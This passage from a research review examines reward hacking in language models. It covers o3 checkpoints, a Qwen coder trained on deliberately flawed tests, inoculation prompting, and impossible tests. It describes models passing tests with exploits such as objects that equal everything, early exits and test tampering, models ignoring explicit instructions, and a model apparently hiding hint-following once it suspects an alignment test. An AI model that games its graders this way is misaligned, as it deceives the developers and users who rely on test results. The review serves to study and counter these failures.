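The honesty experiment is less open to this objection. It is entirely believable that a company's leadership wants honesty, and the late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time in that condition. In the other condition, leadership wants the task finished at any cost and the grader rewards an honest admission of failure. Such a reward is strange for a grader that runs unit tests, yet the documents had their largest effect in this condition.

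The o3 results are limited because they come from one training run, mostly on short tasks. Each reported rate comes from a single fine-tuned copy, and the very high probabilities account for the limited number of test answers but not for variation between fine-tuning runs. When the team repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the rates differed by up to 6 points. That is small compared with the honesty result but matters more for the smaller style gaps. The five sets of documents also overlapped heavily, so fully independent runs might have differed more.

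Højmark and colleagues had to adjust the documents and training recipe a good deal before the method worked. If someone tries it on a new model and finds no gap, they won't know whether the model isn't a reward-seeker or just didn't believe the documents. A more capable model might also notice that its new beliefs are false. The team searched their transcripts for signs of this and found no clear cases, but they aren't sure the method will keep working.

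Nobody outside OpenAI uses these checkpoints, which lacked the safety training that precedes a release. The released o3 followed reward hints less often than the late checkpoint did. But when it declined a hint, it often reasoned at length about being in an alignment test, according to one participant in the discussion of the toy environment. Safety training may have weakened the tendency to follow hints, taught the model when to hide it, or both.

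### Learning to predict the tests before exploiting them

The o3 study has only four snapshots. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) followed a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, closely through training to see how a model learns about its grader. They trained it on programming problems with deliberately flawed tests. A program could pass by returning an object that compares equal to everything, by exiting early, or by tampering with the test configuration. They measured V with a complete test suite that was not used in training.

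At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the model a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each one solved the problem, whether the tests would accept it, and how it might pass the tests without being correct. Two other language models scored the model's answers from 0 to 5.

| Development | Training step |
|---|---|
| Judges correctness above a set threshold | 27 |
| Predicts the tests' verdict above the threshold | 47 |
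| Explains exploits above the threshold | 103 |
| Hacks at least 25% of problems, twice in a row | 164 |

The order is suggestive, but the thresholds are on different scales, and a stricter or looser definition of hacking would move the last row. Single exploits also appeared much earlier. At step 40, for example, the model used the object that equals everything and seemed to think this was a legitimate solution. By step 140, it submitted the same trick while noting that the trick did not solve the problem but would pass the tests.

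The two submissions get the same score but belong in different columns of the table at the start of this section. At step 40 the model seems to have stumbled on a habit that earns reward, whereas by step 140 it is acting on a belief about the grader. Across a fixed set of exploits, the share the model defended as correct fell from 82% at step 40 to 14% at step 200, and the share it acknowledged as wrong rose from 11% to 74%.

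The answers also helped to predict later hacking, and a developer who looked only at the current rate of hacking would have worried about the wrong checkpoints. Some checkpoints hacked less than 5% of the time but did well on all three questions, and 20 steps later they hacked 37% of the time. Checkpoints that hacked 15–30% of the time but did badly on the questions reached only 25%.

At step 180, Beigi and colleagues switched one copy of the model to the complete tests, which did not reward the exploits. Hacking fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%, but the model could still explain the exploits just as well. When they brought the flawed tests back after 80 steps, the model returned to frequent hacking in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

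The questions measure an ability that a careful human programmer would also have. Knowing that a test accepts a fake object helps with improving the test, and Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that a model can use the ability to improve a test or to exploit it. They also found that suppressing the related directions in the model's activations cut hacking by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on coding without a grader fell only from 61% to 59%. This links the ability to the hacking, but the intervention also removed some partly correct solutions and increased ordinary failures. The experiment covers three planted flaws, so it may not describe how models find flaws that nobody planted.

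### Changing what a reward teaches

If a developer can't find every flaw in the tests, she can change the instructions that come with them. In *inoculation prompting*, she tells the model during training that the behaviour she expects the grader to reward by mistake is acceptable. For example, the prompt might say that any way of passing the tests is fine, including special-casing them. This changes what the model learns when that behaviour is rewarded.

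Suppose that, before training, the model follows its instructions 90% of the time, and the other 10% of the time it does whatever will pass. On a set of hard bugs, an honest patch passes 20% of the time and an exploit always passes.

| Instruction | Passes while following instructions | Passes while ignoring them | Share of rewarded patches that ignore instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't exploit the tests | 18% of all patches | 10% | 36% |
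| Exploiting the tests is fine | 90% | 10% | 10% |

Under the prohibition, patches that violate the instruction are 10% of the total but a far larger share of those rewarded, so training strengthens defiance along with the exploit. Under the permission, a model that follows instructions uses the exploit too, so training gives defiance no extra reward, even though the exploit itself is rewarded equally in both cases.

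Defiance may spread beyond the exploit itself. Højmark and colleagues cite experiments, including those by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in which training on open reward hacking made models behave worse on prompts unlike those in training. Citing MacDiarmid, Wichers, Tan and their respective colleagues, they say that inoculation prompting can partly counter this by bringing what the developer asks for closer to what the grader rewards.

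Permission leaves the share of defiant patches in the example at 10%, so the reward gives no advantage to a model that follows instructions over one that already cares only about passing. The model also gets plenty of practice with the exploit. If it learns to exploit tests when it has permission, its later behaviour depends on what it takes for permission. It might treat a user's request to "just get the tests to pass" as permission to exploit them. Højmark and colleagues note that inoculated models can still generalise in undesirable ways, and cite a 2026 paper by Dubiński and colleagues which warns that common remedies can leave misalignment hidden until something in the context triggers it.

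Where she can fix the tests, the developer should do that first, because honest repairs then earn the reward.

### When a test is wrong

Some tests can't be passed honestly. To check that Redwood's models still hacked after fine-tuning, Højmark and colleagues used tasks with three ordinary tests and one impossible one. The impossible test gives the same input as the first test but expects a different output, so no ordinary function can pass both.

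A test is evidence of what the user wants, and here the evidence conflicts. The task description and the first test agree, so the impossible test is much more likely to be a mistake than a real requirement. A model that pursued the intention would write the function as described, leave the impossible test failing and tell the user about the contradiction. A model that pursued the grader's verdict would look for a way to pass the test, for instance by editing the test file or writing a special case for that input.

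The fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b reward hacker passed the impossible test in 39% of runs, compared with 16% for the original model after the same fine-tuning. So even without training in reward hacking, the model quite often tried to satisfy a contradictory test.

Benchmarks and training sets contain less obvious versions of this problem, such as the hidden tests that required a function name the task never mentioned. The user's wishes are harder to infer in that case, because the name might be a mistake or a project convention. A model could reasonably search the code for such a convention and report the conflict if it found none.

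Developers can put such advice in writing, and OpenAI already publishes a Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. Højmark and colleagues say the spec might influence a model more than the grader does, because their experiment never set the two against each other. But in the toy environment, the late o3 checkpoint sometimes followed the reward hint even when the prompt plainly told it not to, which is a reason for caution.

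Training can also work against the advice. If the grader gives zero for reporting that a test is impossible and full marks for special-casing it, every such task rewards the model for ignoring what its developer wrote. For the model to keep following the advice through training, the grader has to give credit for the report.
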